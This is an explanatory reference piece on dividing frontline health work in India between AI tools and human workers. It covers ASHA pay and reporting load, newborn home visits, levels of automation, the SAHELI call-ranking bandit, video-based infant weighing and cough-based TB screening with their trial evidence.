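# Dividing Frontline Health Work Between AI and Human Workers

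## Frontline health workers and the steps where AI enters their work

Frontline health workers give first-contact care or advice in homes and small clinics. They range from village volunteers with a few weeks of training to nurses and clinical officers with years of training. Governments, charities and companies have begun to give these workers artificial intelligence tools, such as apps that screen for disease, software that transcribes and summarises visits, chatbots that answer clinical questions, and alerts that prompt a worker to ask or check something. How much of the job software can safely take over depends a good deal on who does it now, what they are paid for each part of it, and how much data entry they already do in the evenings.

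### ASHAs and ANMs

India has the largest such workforce. Its village health workers, called Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), serve the communities they live in. The programme dates from 2005 and recruits married village women with at least a middle-school education, according to New Lines Magazine's *India's Digital Health Push Is Overworking Its Front-Line Women*. The National Health Systems Resource Centre, the health ministry's technical support body, reported 1.003 million ASHAs in position in 2022–23 in its *ASHA Update 2023* (2023). A more recent government factsheet puts the number above 1.04 million, according to IANS's *Over 10.40 lakh ASHAs, 10.58 lakh Anganwadi workers strengthening rural institutions* (2026).

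The norm is one ASHA to about 1,000 people. In Delhi the figure is nearer 2,000, according to The Pioneer's *Monthly incentive for ASHA workers hiked to Rs 6,000* (2026). Karnataka's health department has decided to allow up to 2,000 people per ASHA in rural areas and 3,000 in larger towns. A union leader said in Deccan Herald's *Karnataka ASHA Workers Threaten Indefinite Strike from Feb 27 Over Rationalisation* that this would put 7,000 to 8,000 women out of work. Even if an app saves ASHAs time, a department can fill that time by assigning each of them more people.

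An ASHA starts with three to four weeks of training, according to *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024), a field study of a chatbot for ASHAs' questions. For later training, national trainers teach state trainers, who teach district and block trainers, who teach her. She can also earn two certificates, one in maternal, child and adolescent health and one in newer services, from chronic disease to palliative care. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare (2026) offers Rs 5,000 for each certificate.

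An ASHA's supervisor is the Auxiliary Nurse-Midwife, or ANM, whom the government formally employs after 18 months of training. An ASHA rings her ANM when she is unsure. But one ANM covers ASHAs in several villages, and Ramjee and colleagues add that ANMs, whose own schooling is often limited, may not have the answer either. The number of ASHAs per ANM is hard to establish. An older ministerial reply to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, gave totals of 72,616 ANMs and 895,000 ASHAs under the rural health mission, or about twelve ASHAs to each ANM, but it included only the ANMs whom the mission itself engaged. Vacancies can make matters much worse, because a system that passes hard questions up to the ANM depends on that post being filled. In Himachal Pradesh, only 694 of 2,304 posts for female health workers (the usual official title for an ANM's post) were filled in August 2026,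 according to ETV Bharat's Hindi report on the vacancies (2026).

### Volunteers, officially

Officially, ASHAs are not government employees, though press accounts disagree on this, and CNA's *As AI reaches rural India* calls them "government-employed". In December 2025 a member of parliament asked whether the government would recognise ASHAs as formal employees under the Code on Wages. The labour minister replied, in the Ministry of Labour and Employment's *Social Security Benefits to ASHA Workers* (2025), that ASHAs "are community health volunteers and are entitled to task/activity-based incentives". The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Social Security for ASHA Workers in Kerala* (2025) used almost the same words eleven days later. ASHAs get accident and life insurance, a subsidised pension scheme and family health cover, but they do not have a government post or a salary.

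ASHAs are volunteers who receive incentives, while ANMs are employees. This distinction will matter in deciding who is liable for an AI tool's mistake, but whether the ASHAs' status is fair remains disputed. Karnataka's ASHAs have made recognition as government employees their main demand since the scheme began, according to The New Indian Express' *Karnataka ASHA workers' long fight for raise and recognition*. Two physicians quoted in the article argue that the job has effectively become full-time, and one of them, Swathi SB, says the word "volunteer" serves to justify low pay.

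### Pay by the task, and by the entry

In March 2025 the central government approved a rise in the fixed monthly incentive from Rs 2,000 to Rs 3,500 (Onmanorama, 2025). Although it is called fixed, the incentive is the sum of payments for thirteen routine tasks listed in the National Health Mission's *ASHA Incentives* (2025), such as Rs 400 for the monthly list of expectant mothers and Rs 200 for bringing children to immunisation. Eight of the thirteen, worth Rs 2,300 or about two-thirds of the total, pay for keeping lists, family folders and registers up to date.

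ASHAs earn the rest of their pay task by task. An ASHA gets Rs 250 for the full set of home visits to a newborn, Rs 10 for each completed risk form for chronic disease, and Rs 50 for entering a tuberculosis patient's bank details in a government portal within 15 days of the start of treatment. States add their own money, in amounts that vary widely. Kerala adds Rs 6,000 a month and Manipur Rs 1,000, according to a list the government gave the Rajya Sabha (2025), parliament's upper house. Approved money can also be slow to arrive. When Karnataka's ASHAs called off a strike of nearly two weeks in November 2026, The New Indian Express still reported the central share as Rs 2,000, and the union was still pressing for the Rs 1,500 rise.

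Payment also depends on data entry. In Karnataka, ASHAs receive the central incentive only after the primary health community officer who leads them enters their work in a portal. Many of these officer posts are vacant, and the workers told Deccan Herald that the vacancies hurt their incentive payments.

### The reporting load

ASHAs already use a lot of software before any AI is added to their work. Rohini Pawar, an ASHA in Maharashtra, told New Lines Magazine that she uses seven apps, plus WhatsApp groups and spreadsheets for her supervisors, and still keeps the paper registers. Some nights this takes her until midnight. Netradipa Patil, also in Maharashtra, needs almost two days to enter 200 patients in Ni-kshay, the tuberculosis programme's app. The app for health identity cards logs her out every 15 minutes and cannot save a half-finished form, so a slow typist has to start again. Most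 ASHAs do this work on phones they bought themselves.

The records can also be inaccurate. Anand Dixit, who trains health workers in Bihar for the non-profit Jhpiego, says that sons and husbands often fill in the forms, and he recalls that an entry for a man who had already died was accepted. Sunita Rani, a union leader in Haryana, says that some ASHAs record vaccinations that never took place because their pay depends on the record, sometimes under pressure from officials who have their own targets. No one has used these accounts to estimate an error rate. But the incentive is real, and a model that chooses households from such records will pass over children who were falsely recorded as vaccinated.

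In October 2026, resentment in Karnataka led the state's ASHA union to announce a boycott of work on a government app called Samastha. According to ETV Bharat's Kannada report (2026), the union complained of failed uploads, duplicate entries and digital reports that did not match the paper ones. It also said that software updates had erased old records that ASHAs needed as proof of work to get paid. The union said that its members do not oppose technology and want devices, training and technical support. They would probably welcome a tool that takes over one of their existing forms, but not an eighth app.

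### Counterparts in Kenya, Rwanda and Nigeria

In other countries, frontline health workers can have very different jobs and training. Kenya has community health promoters, who visit households much as ASHAs do, and clinical officers, who hold a diploma of about three years and diagnose and prescribe in clinics that may have no doctor. Rwandan villages elect volunteer community health workers, who receive performance payments largely through cooperatives. Nigeria's community health extension workers train for two or three years and typically work in primary health centres for a salary. A clinical officer's training often allows her to recognise a wrong AI suggestion, but an ASHA with four weeks of training may not know enough to do so. A good result in a Nairobi clinic therefore may not carry over to an Indian village.

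### One visit to a newborn of two kilos

Suppose a woman in India comes home from the district hospital with a baby who weighs 2.0 kg. About 18 per cent of Indian babies weigh less than 2.5 kg at birth, and prematurity and low birth weight account for 48 per cent of deaths in the first month, according to UNICEF figures cited by CNA. India already has a home-visit programme for newborns. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare reports that more than 14.6 million babies, or 89.3 per cent, had their scheduled visits in 2023–24.

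The ASHA has to choose to spend time on this household rather than others. A baby born in hospital normally gets six visits, on days 3, 7, 14, 21, 28 and 42. Under the NHSRC (2021) job aid, a baby under 2,300 g should get a visit every day for the first week if possible, then one every three days until day 28, and one more on day 42 if the baby is improving, for a total of as many as fifteen. The national payment schedule includes no separate payment for the extra visits in those six weeks, so Rs 250 spread over fifteen visits is about Rs 17 each. The ASHA also has to know that the baby exists. Many Indian women go to their parents' village to give birth, which leaves the mother on one ASHA's list and the baby in another's territory.

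At the house she washes her hands, weighs the baby and takes its temperature. In the leaflet from NHM Assam, the state's branch of the National Health Mission, a baby under 1.8 kg goes to a special newborn care unit, and one under 2.5 kg stays at home with extra warmth and more frequent feeds. Under the job aid, a baby below 2.3 kg gets extra daily visits. The baby in the example weighs between 1.8 and 2.3 kg, so an error of a few hundred grams can change its care. If the scale reads 300 g too high, the baby misses the daily visits. If the scale shows 2.0 kg when the true weight is 1.75 kg, a baby who belongs in hospital stays at home. The same errors are possible with any tool that replaces the scale, such as Shishu Maapan, an app that estimates weight from a short phone video.

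She records the visit on a form for high-risk babies and, in some states, again in a register and an app. The entry is a medical record and, in effect, a claim for payment. If the baby is sleepy and slow to feed, she may not know whether that is normal for its size. She can call the ANM, who may be three villages away, or type the question into a chatbot such as ASHABot.

The ASHA counsels the family throughout the visit, and in the Assam leaflet she starts before weighing the baby. She explains how to keep the baby warm and asks the mother to breastfeed every two hours. She also persuades the family not to bathe the baby early or use bottles, which may mean convincing a grandmother who has firm views. The *SSBSK Operational Guideline 2026* (2026), for India's home-visit programme, has added a duty to recognise signs of distress in the mother after birth, counsel her with empathy and refer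 her if necessary.

The instructions differ on when an ASHA should refer a low-weight baby. Under the Assam leaflet, she refers a baby who is not gaining weight at a later visit. Under the job aid, she refers one who is not gaining and is still below 2,300 g on day 28. Most newborns lose some weight in their first days, so applying the Assam rule literally on day 3 would send many healthy babies to hospital. The job aid's rule could leave a failing baby at home for weeks if she read it as the only ground for referral. An experienced ASHA uses her judgement to resolve this, but a programmer writing an alert has to choose a rule. Even after a referral, the family still has to agree to go, find the fare and arrange care for the older children.

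Follow-up is the last and longest step. She weighs the baby on days 7, 15, 21, 28 and 42. If the baby was referred for poor growth at day 28, she keeps visiting and weighing it every week until it is two months old, and she stays in touch with the family until the child is two. From the third month, she earns Rs 50 a quarter for this follow-up.

The pipeline has seven steps: choosing the household, measuring, recording, seeking advice, counselling, referring and following up. AI can enter at any of them. An error at one step can also affect later ones. A wrong weight on day 3 goes into the record, the advice is then based on it, and the result can be a decision not to refer.

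### Automating and assisting

An AI automates a step when its output takes effect without a person approving each case, and assists when a person receives the output and decides what to do with it. Engineers have long made finer distinctions. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, describes ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. It offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 it acts by itself. It always informs the person at level 7, only on request at level 8, only when it determines that it should at level 9, and never at level 10. The line between assisting and automating falls between levels 5 and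 6, because from level 6 the computer can act without the person's approval.

Their paper also separates four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each can be automated to a different level. An app might estimate a baby's weight with no human check and still leave the referral entirely to the ASHA, so calling the whole app "assistive" would hide the fact that nobody checks the weight estimate. The two arrangements for the newborn visit look roughly like this.

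| Step | AI assists | AI automates |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the household | An app ranks newborns by risk and the ASHA plans her day | The app sets her list and leaves the rest off |
| Measuring | An app estimates the weight and she compares it with a scale | The estimate goes straight into the record |
| Recording | Software drafts the form and she corrects it before saving | Software files the form unread |
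| Seeking advice | A chatbot answers the ASHA, who weighs the answer | A chatbot's answer goes directly to the mother |
| Counselling | An app suggests points to raise | A chatbot counsels the mother by phone |
| Referring | An app suggests referral and the ASHA talks to the family | The system books or withholds the referral |
| Following up | An app reminds her that a weighing is due | An automatic call closes the case if nobody reports a problem |

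How well the middle column works depends on how much time the worker has for it. ASHAs in Telangana protested in 2025 against demands for 200 to 300 chronic-disease screenings a day, according to Deccan Chronicle's *ASHA workers protest GPS tracking, low wages*. In an eight-hour day, that leaves about two minutes per person, including walking. At that pace, an ASHA who taps "approve" is nominally working at level 5 but in practice at a higher level, because she has little time to check what she is approving.

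### Four tests for each step

Levels describe an arrangement, not its quality. The four tests below apply to each step separately. They are this reference's own, not a published instrument.

Some AI errors are easier than others to catch before they do harm. If a draft form records a baby boy as a girl, the ASHA will notice while she is still in the house. But if an app leaves a baby off her visit list, she has no error in front of her to catch, and nobody checks the houses she did not visit.

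One test is whether the harm from an error can be undone. A family sent to hospital unnecessarily loses a day's wages and a bus fare, and may trust the next referral less, but a baby can die if a referral is missed. The same step can therefore pass the test for one kind of error and fail it for the other, which is a reason to give software more freedom to raise concerns than to dismiss them.

Tasks differ in how much they depend on a relationship or on consent. A reminder that day 7 has come depends on neither, while persuading a frightened family to go to hospital may depend on little else. In Millennium Post's *Is AI replacing ASHA workers?*, Shweta Raj, an ASHA in Delhi, says that "a chatbot cannot notice what goes unsaid" and that most of her work needs a human being. She has a stake in the answer, and how much of the work needs a human is an empirical question whose answer differs from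 step to step. But she also knows which household stopped trusting the health system after a difficult delivery, and that knowledge is unlikely to be in any of the seven apps.

Someone with the power to correct an error should answer for it, and the arrangement in Karnataka is a poor model for this. When an upload fails, the ASHA loses the payment, although she can't repair the app or the server, and the people who can repair them lose nothing. If an AI summary goes wrong under the same arrangement, she will get the blame, and the fault will remain in the software that other villages use.

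### A rule for expected harm

The first two tests have a simple arithmetic behind them. Let p be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that someone catches in time, and C the average cost of an error that nobody catches. The expected harm per case is

p × (1 − d) × C

This example compares two tools using invented numbers and counts each uncaught error as 100 units of harm. The first tool drafts the visit form and makes an error in 10 per cent of visits, but the ASHA reads each draft on the spot and catches 95 per cent of the errors. Its expected harm is 0.10 × 0.05 × 100, or 0.5 units per visit. The second tool decides which newborns need a visit and wrongly drops 1 per cent of them. Nobody checks the ones it drops, so d is zero, and the expected harm is 0.01 × 1 × 100, or 1 unit per newborn. Over 10,000 cases, the drafting tool makes 1,000 errors, of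 which 50 go uncaught, while the selection tool makes 100, all of which go uncaught. The selection tool therefore does twice the harm with a tenth as many errors, and the gap is probably wider in practice because a missed baby is likely to be far more harmful than a wrong form.

The result depends heavily on d. If the ASHA caught 90 per cent of the drafting errors instead of 95, the two tools would do equal harm. d also changes with p, because people check less carefully when a tool is usually right. If a better model halves the drafting error rate to 5 per cent, but the ASHA is reassured and now catches only 80 per cent of the errors, expected harm rises from 0.5 to 1 unit. A test of the model's accuracy alone would still show an improvement.

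The rule leaves out the time it takes to catch an error, which an ASHA may not have. It has to be calculated separately for each kind of error, since a weight that reads too low and one that reads too high have very different consequences. It also gives an average, which hides the difference between a thousand ASHAs who each make their own mistakes and one model that makes the same mistake in a thousand villages on the same morning. The result means little until it is compared with the same calculation for the present arrangement. If the ASHA's handwritten list misses 3 per cent of newborns, the tool misses 1 per cent, and nobody catches the omissions in either case, the tool is safer.

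## Choosing whom to visit, measuring and screening

Before a health worker can advise anyone, somebody has to decide whom she contacts, and then she has to find out whether that person is ill or at risk. Software in India now does parts of both jobs by ranking mothers for phone calls, estimating a newborn's weight from a video and sorting coughs by the risk of tuberculosis. In all three uses, people whom the software wrongly passes over seldom come to anyone's attention.

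### Ranking mothers for a phone call

ARMMAN, a non-profit in Mumbai, runs a service called mMitra that sends pregnant women and new mothers a recorded health message every week until the child is one. About 90 per cent of these women live below the World Bank's poverty line. Many stop listening, and about 22 per cent drop out within three months. A phone call from a health worker can bring some of them back, but ARMMAN has only a few tens of callers for thousands of mothers. Researchers at Google and Harvard therefore built SAHELI, a system that picks the mothers to call each week. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), an account by the project's own team, reports that SAHELI went live in April 2022 and has served more than 350,000 mothers.

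SAHELI uses a model called a restless multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with too few coins to play them all. Here each mother is an arm, and calling her is a pull. The bandit is "restless" because a mother's behaviour can change whether or not anyone calls her.

In the model, a mother is engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. Each mother has four probabilities of being engaged next week, one for each combination of whether she is engaged now and whether she gets a call. The planner scores one point per engaged mother per week and can make only K calls.

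Finding the best plan for thousands of mothers over many weeks would take far too much computation, so SAHELI uses a shortcut that the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988. Imagine that the planner earns a bonus, λ, for leaving a mother alone. Her Whittle index is the smallest bonus that would make leaving her alone as good as calling her:

W(s) = the smallest λ for which Q(s, no call) = Q(s, call)

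Here s is her present state and Q is the total score the planner can expect from then on, including bonuses. A high index means that the planner can expect a much lower score if she is not called. Each week the software calculates an index for every eligible mother, and the K mothers with the highest indices get calls. This shortcut does not always give the best plan. *Indexability is Not Enough for Whittle* (2022) reports that a different rule led to more engagement in simulations of ARMMAN's programme with 1,000 calls a week.

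### Two mothers who stopped listening

Suppose that Lata and Rukmini both missed last week's message, and the health worker has time for one call. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Lata | Rukmini |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening next week without a call | 60% | 5% |
| Chance of listening next week with a call | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of continuing once she is listening | 70% | 90% |
| Gain next week from a call | 0.30 | 0.25 |
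| Total gain in weeks of listening | 0.33 | 1.67 |

Rukmini gets the call because its effect on her lasts longer, although calling Lata would do more for listening next week. Lata usually starts listening again without a call. Listening this week raises her chance of listening next week by only 10 percentage points (70 minus 60), so a tenth of the gain from a call survives each week. The total gain is 0.30 + 0.03 + 0.003 and so on, or 0.30 ÷ (1 − 0.10) = 0.33 weeks of listening. For Rukmini, 85 per cent of the gain survives each week (90 minus 5), so the total is 0.25 ÷ (1 − 0.85) = 1.67 weeks. These totals are exactly the two Whittle indices if a call does nothing for a mother who is already listening and later weeks count as much as earlier ones.

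Women like Rukmini are common. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) defines a mother as "non-recoverable" if she has less than a 20 per cent chance of returning without a call, and 48 per cent of the mothers in the study met this definition. In some of the study's simulations, planning only one week ahead did worse than picking mothers at random.

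The software can't observe these probabilities for a new mother, so it estimates them from similar mothers. Mate and colleagues sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 groups by their listening patterns, and used registration details, such as age, education, income and who owns the phone, to predict which group a newcomer belonged to. A later version uses decision-focused learning, which trains the model to choose well whom to call instead of predicting listening as accurately as possible, so a wrong probability matters only if it changes who gets a call.

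### What the field trials found

The first trial began in April 2021 and randomly divided 23,003 mothers into three groups. One group got no extra calls. Health workers made about 225 calls a week to each of the other two, calling mothers in order of enrolment in one and mothers chosen by the software in the other. Each week for seven weeks, Mate and colleagues counted how many fewer mothers were listening than at the start, then added up the weekly counts. The total in the group without calls was 1,944. Calls in order of enrolment reduced this total by 101, which could easily be chance (p = 0.74). Calls to mothers chosen by the software reduced it by 622, or 32 per cent (p = 0.044), which is about 0.4 extra weeks of listening per call.

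The most important comparison is between the software and the same number of calls made in order of enrolment, and that result was weaker (p = 0.098). Some of the software's advantage may also not need AI. In the first week, all the software's calls went to mothers who had stopped listening, while 36 per cent of calls in the enrolment-order group went to mothers who were still listening. A clerk with a spreadsheet could skip those mothers, but the trial did not test that simpler rule.

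A later trial compared three groups of 3,000 mothers. The decision-focused model chose which mothers to call in one group, the older type of model chose in another, and the third group got no calls. The first two groups each got 300 calls a week for six weeks. Verma and colleagues report 1,765 drops in the group without calls. Calls chosen by the decision-focused model prevented 560 drops, or about 31 per cent, and those chosen by the older model prevented 181, or about 10 per cent. The older approach had achieved 32 per cent in 2021 with far fewer calls per mother, so the effect seems to vary a good deal between groups of mothers.

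More listening is useful only if it changes what mothers do. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to test this, found encouraging trends that the team later described as statistically inconclusive. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial with 34,453 mothers. The software chose mothers in both halves of the trial, but health workers called only those it chose in the treatment half, between February and April 2024. Interviewers who did not know which half a mother was in later asked her 23 questions about her health and her baby. They reached 701 mothers in the treatment half and 850 in the control half.

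In the first two of the trial's three cohorts, 30.6 per cent of mothers who were called were still taking calcium after delivery, compared with 24.4 per cent of those who were not (p = 0.041). The figures for iron were 28.3 and 23.4 per cent (p = 0.098). The third cohort showed no significant difference, which Dasgupta and colleagues attribute to its mothers already listening more. The mothers reported their own supplement use, and the trial did not measure illness or deaths.

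This is weak evidence of better health behaviour. About one of the 23 questions should pass the usual threshold of p = 0.05 by chance, and two did. The other was the baby's birth weight, on which mothers who were called scored 0.84 and the rest 0.77 (p = 0.008). The paper treats this as a sign of better knowledge, but 99 per cent of mothers in both groups said they knew the weight. The paper's scoring table also gives credit only for an answer of 2.5 kg or more, so a mother who correctly remembered a baby of 2.2 kg would score nothing.

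The comparison may also overstate the benefit of the calls. The treatment group included only mothers who had answered the health worker's call, while the control group included some who would not have picked up. Women who answer such calls may be more likely to take their tablets, and matching the two groups by Whittle index probably removes only part of that difference. And because the control mothers got no calls, the trial can't separate the benefit of choosing mothers well from the benefit of calling anyone.

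Software can also choose when to call. Kilkari, the government's own message service, has more than 10 million registered mothers and tries each message up to nine times. *Learning to Call* (Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler bandit algorithm that learns which time of day suits each mother, with about 6,500 women in each of two groups in Odisha. In early 2025, mothers answered 46.3 per cent of the calls timed by the software and 44.8 per cent of those timed at random. The software's group had already been half a percentage point ahead before the change, so the real gain was probably about one point. The gain is small, but a badly timed call does little harm because the system tries again, so call timing is an easy choice to automate.

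### Who never gets a call

SAHELI also automates the choice of whom to call. The list goes to the health workers' app each week, and a person makes every call, but no one approves the names. A mother who badly needs help can still rank low if the model predicts that a call won't make her more likely to listen. If a call raised Rukmini's chance of listening from 5 per cent to only 7, her index would fall to 0.13 and Lata would get the call.

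ARMMAN gives each mother a risk score from 0 to 3, with one point each for little education, low income and not owning a phone. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) examined a 2021 deployment with 71 calls a week for 2,127 eligible mothers. A large share of the calls went to mothers with scores of 0 or 1, who ARMMAN thought had other support and needed the calls less.

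Jain and colleagues simulated a remedy in which the software earns no extra points for low-risk mothers' listening. This left 388 of the 597 high-risk mothers with no chance of a call, because the software still favoured the high-risk mothers whose listening was easiest to improve. They then tried a method in which a manager gives an instruction such as "move calls from low-risk to high-risk mothers" and the software works out a scoring system to match. That left only seven mothers with no chance of a call, but the extra calls did little for listening. One instruction raised calls to less-educated mothers by 25 per cent and their listening by 0.4 per cent. A manager who gives that instruction has to believe that fairness, or the greater value of each message to a poor mother, justifies taking calls from others. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) builds such a belief into the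 model by aiming for equal outcomes instead of the highest total.

*Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) reports that ARMMAN does not record caste or religion, and that its partners test for fairness by education and income. Leaving out caste and religion protects women if the data leak, but it also prevents anyone from checking directly whether the ranking gives some castes fewer calls.

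Some women are excluded before the ranking starts. To qualify for a call in the trial of health behaviour, a mother needed to have answered at least one recorded message in the previous four weeks, which showed that her number still worked. A woman who had lost the use of the family phone five weeks earlier would not qualify, and one who had never had a phone would not be in the programme.

An ASHA's home visits would be harder to rank than these phone calls. Village registers are unreliable, whereas the phone system logs how long each mother listens, and nobody has a financial reason to falsify the log. A model for home visits would also need a better goal than listening, such as finding sick newborns early, which would require reliable data on which newborns fell ill.

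### Weighing a baby by video

Shishu Maapan, an app made by the non-profit Wadhwani AI, estimates a baby's weight, length and head circumference from a phone video of about 30 seconds. It covers babies up to 42 days old, the period when ASHAs make newborn visits. Wadhwani AI told CNA that it trained the model on data from more than 30,000 infants and built it to work offline on cheap Android phones. In Daman district, on India's west coast, the local administration has taken over the app and added it to its existing ASHA platform. Jyotsna Patel, an ASHA there, says some mothers now lay out the sheet used for the measurement themselves to see whether the baby has gained weight.

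A member of the product team told Shivangi Saxena, who covered an AI summit in Delhi for Deutsche Welle in Hindi, that the app gives a result in 10 to 12 seconds, while measuring by hand takes 25 to 30 minutes. Both figures are the developer's claims, and the longer one presumably covers unpacking and using all the instruments, since a spring scale alone is quick. Neither news report gives an accuracy figure from Wadhwani AI or an independent test, so it is unclear whether the app is accurate enough to replace a scale.

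To see why, suppose the app's errors scatter around the true weight with a standard deviation of 150 g, an invented figure. The app would then weigh a 1.7 kg baby at 1.8 kg or more about a quarter of the time, even though that baby belongs in a special care unit under the Assam leaflet's 1.8 kg limit. Tracking growth is even harder because it compares two readings, and both contain an error. A healthy newborn gains roughly 200 g a week once it feeds well, but about one in six babies who gained that much would appear to have lost weight, and half of those who gained nothing would appear to have grown. Growth readings would be more accurate if the app misjudged the same baby by the same amount each time.

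Models that estimate a quantity from images tend to pull unusual cases towards the middle, so the app may well dangerously overestimate the weight of a very small baby. The average error over all babies could hide this. A useful test would report errors separately for babies under 2 kg, weighed on a good scale by people with no stake in the app. Until someone publishes such a test, a careful programme would keep the scale and use it at least for any baby who looks small or whose estimated weight is near a cut-off.

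### Screening coughs for tuberculosis

To use Swaasa, made by Salcit Technologies in Hyderabad, a person coughs into a phone and answers questions about symptoms. The software filters out background noise, picks out the coughs and combines their sound with the answers to rate the risk of tuberculosis (TB) as low, medium or high. The result is a reason to test someone, not a diagnosis. *Development and clinical validation of Swaasa AI platform* (Yellapu, Rudraraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the development of the TB version using coughs collected at Andhra Medical College. Salcit's chief executive co-wrote the paper.

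A screen's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. The published figures for Swaasa's TB screening come from its developer, Salcit, whose validation studies put sensitivity at 80 per cent and specificity at 65 per cent. *Prospective field deployment of Swaasa® AI for community-based screening of tuberculosis* (Nammi, Sripada and colleagues, 2026), which reports these figures, was written partly by Salcit employees.

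More studies of cough software would be useful. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a review, reports that accuracy varies widely between studies and that developers ran many of the evaluations themselves. Many studies also compare known patients with a separately chosen group of people without the disease, which is usually easier than identifying who has the disease in an ordinary village. *Clinical validation of the Swaasa® artificial intelligence platform using cough sounds*, a newer study of Swaasa for other lung diseases, leaves its effects on workflow and patients to later research.

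The largest field test took place in East Godavari district, Andhra Pradesh, between February and April 2026. ASHAs and ANMs went from house to house with Swaasa's field staff and screened 7,879 people from groups at higher risk. The app flagged 780 of them for a genetic test for TB bacteria, and 11 of those tested (1.41 per cent) had the disease. Earlier case finding in the same area, which relied more on symptoms and included hospital outpatients, had found TB in 24 of 1,791 people tested (1.34 per cent).

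In the app's favor, four of the 11 patients had no symptoms, and a worker asking about coughs and fevers might well have missed them. But finding them meant testing 757 people without symptoms. The other seven were among just 23 flagged people who had symptoms, and a careful questionnaire might have found them without any analysis of sound.

The trial can't show how many TB cases the app missed, because health workers did not systematically test the people it had cleared. If 3 in every 1,000 people screened had TB, there would have been about 24 cases, and the app found fewer than half of them. The app also flagged only 780 people, whereas the 65 per cent specificity reported in its validation implies about 2,750. Users can set the app's threshold, and a stricter setting would explain the difference, but it would normally miss more patients too. The claimed sensitivity of 80 per cent may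 therefore not apply to the version used in these villages.

### Three cases among a thousand villagers

Even a much better screen would raise mostly false alarms, because few villagers have TB at any one time. For illustration, if 3 of 1,000 villagers have TB, a screen with 90 per cent sensitivity and 80 per cent specificity would flag, on average, 2.7 of them (0.90 × 3) and about 199 of the other 997 (0.20 × 997). Only about 1.3 per cent of the roughly 202 people flagged would have TB.

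The table repeats the calculation for other screens and groups of 1,000 people.

| Screen and group | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 80% specificity, 3 cases | 2.7 | 199 | 1.3% |
| Salcit's figures (80% and 65%), 3 cases | 2.4 | 349 | 0.7% |
| 90% sensitivity, 98% specificity, 3 cases | 2.7 | 20 | 12% |
| 90% sensitivity, 80% specificity, 30 cases | 27 | 194 | 12% |

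Raising sensitivity from 90 to 100 per cent would barely change the first row. Higher specificity would help, as would screening people who are more likely to be ill, such as those who have a long cough or live with a patient. But screening only people with symptoms misses those who are ill without symptoms, and finding them was the main reason for using the app.

A clear result can mislead too. In the first row, only 0.3 of the roughly 798 people cleared have TB, largely because 99.7 per cent of the villagers were free of TB before the screening. A man who has been losing weight and coughing for a month still needs a test even if the app clears him, and a worker who sends him home without one because of that result has made things worse.

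### After a flag

In a village of 1,000 people with one ASHA, 202 flags mean she has to talk to 202 people. At 15 minutes each, that takes about 50 hours, before anyone travels to a clinic or gives a sample. She has to explain that the person probably does not have TB but still needs a test, and some families will fear their neighbours' reaction more than the disease. Then someone has to collect the sample, make sure the result comes back and start treatment if it is positive.

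Screening also adds to laboratories' work. The two health centres in East Godavari carried out 353 TB tests in the three months from November 2025 to January 2026, and 547 in March 2026 alone, when the Swaasa app was in use. They kept up with TB testing but not with the follow-up for other conditions. The app also flagged 594 people as being at high risk of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways, but only 160 of them got a breathing test to check for it. About 94 per cent of those tests were abnormal, but nobody gave the same test to people the app had cleared, so this doesn't establish how well the app distinguishes people who have the disease from those who don't.

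Hospitals in Goa have patient navigators follow up when AI flags a chest X-ray. Software from the Mumbai company Qure.ai marks suspicious spots on the X-rays, including those taken for other reasons. Dr Govind Desai, a chest physician in Goa, told CNA that it had found a small lung nodule within minutes on the X-ray of a patient with an injured shoulder. X-rays sent from small health centres to larger hospitals used to wait seven to ten days for review. A navigator now tracks each alert and guides the patient through a specialist's review and further tests such as a CT scan, sometimes at a hospital 40 km away.

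Desai says the process used to take three to four weeks and now takes three to four days. This is one doctor's account, not a trial result, and the software and the navigators were introduced together, so their separate effects are unknown. The navigators may well account for much of the saving, since faster readings don't help patients book a scan or get to it. Qure.ai's Sagar Sen says the company learned from earlier projects that extra findings just create a new bottleneck if the health system can't deal with them. A district planning to screen for TB should therefore base the app's threshold and the number of houses to visit on how many people it can test and follow up each week.

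### Infection, phones and pilots

Asking people who may have TB to cough on purpose could expose health workers to infection. During the Andhra Pradesh pilot, some villagers coughed directly in front of health workers, who had masks but still worried about catching it. Some workers also disliked holding their personal phones near the mouth of someone who might be infectious. Dr Nammi Vasundhara, the district TB officer who oversaw the pilot, says a larger programme might need dedicated phones. That would be fairer to ASHAs, who mostly buy their own, but it would add to the price of a tool whose appeal is that it needs only a phone the worker already has.

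Personal phones are a problem for privacy too. Shishu Maapan deletes the baby's video from the phone once it has uploaded, according to its developer. Where there is no signal, the video presumably stays on the phone, which the ASHA's family may also use.

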